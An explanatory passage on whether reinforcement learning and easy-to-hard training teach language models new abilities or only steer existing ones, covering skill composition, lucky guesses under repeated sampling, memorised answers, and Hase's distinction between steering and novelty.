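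Training on separate skills seems to be a poor substitute for training on combining them. In *OMEGA*, reinforcement learning often brought models above 69% on individual mathematical skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of those skills together. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed close to zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, while training on combined tasks improves the single skills too. If the model has to learn something new from its training data, one would expect hard data to have this advantage over easy data.

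Examples in a prompt have a similar problem. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), the model has to recognise that a task combines several skills and match each skill to the right step. Examples of the separate skills don't show how to do either.

### Lucky guesses and memorised answers

Repeated sampling can overstate what a model could already do. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. With 256 guesses, the chance that at least one is right is 23%, and with 1,024 it is 64%. A model that can rule out most of the numbers will do better still, even if it cannot solve the problem.

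Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems that models rarely solved. Of the 25 hardest GSM8k problems that the base model got right at least once, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had sound solutions to five of six, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had sound solutions to four of six. They also found the same crossing curves in programming, where a program must pass a set of tests and guessing is practically useless.

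The test can also underestimate the base model's ability. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and these models often produced badly formatted or meaningless text. A better prompt might have revealed more ability. But random typing would eventually produce any proof, so a claim that a model "could already" solve a problem means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

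Contamination is harder to deal with. If a base model's pretraining data included the solution to an exam problem, the model may reproduce it once in 100 attempts. Repeated sampling would count this as prior ability, and training could then make the model produce the memorised solution every time, even if it fails on a similar problem with different numbers. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for their test questions, and Burns and colleagues' pretraining caveat raises the same concern.

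Invented tasks can guarantee that the answers are new to a model, but not that the method is. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' renaming scheme allows 11!, or about 40 million, different sets of names, so the model can't have memorised the answers. But it will still have read about modular arithmetic, which the problems use. Only training a model from scratch guarantees that the method is new too.

### Steering a competent model and asking for something new

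In his AXRP interview, Hase distinguished steering a model that people believe to be competent from asking for something truly novel. Success in the second case depends on whether the system's design leads it to learn the right abstractions and combine them correctly.

The experiments with known starting points support this distinction. The model only needed steering to pick the right method for evaluation problems, and training on easy problems worked nearly as well as training on hard ones. But it could not reliably work backwards through more steps, and training on easy problems gave almost no improvement. Some networks trained from scratch have also gone beyond what they had learned, but they relied on a repeated procedure and a suitable architecture or a carefully managed series of harder problems.

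Sun and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics as examples of challenges without known solutions. By late 2026, AI systems had found proofs for famous open problems. Because nobody had found these proofs before, they can't have been in the training text, so a model can find an answer it hasn't stored. But this doesn't show that easy labels taught the systems the necessary skills, which could have come from pretraining or from training on hard problems. Formal proofs are also very different from tasks that nobody can grade, because a computer can check them line by line.

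For tasks of that kind, people may not know which of Hase's two situations they are in. Repeated sampling, even with 256 attempts, can reveal a hidden ability only if someone can recognise a correct answer.
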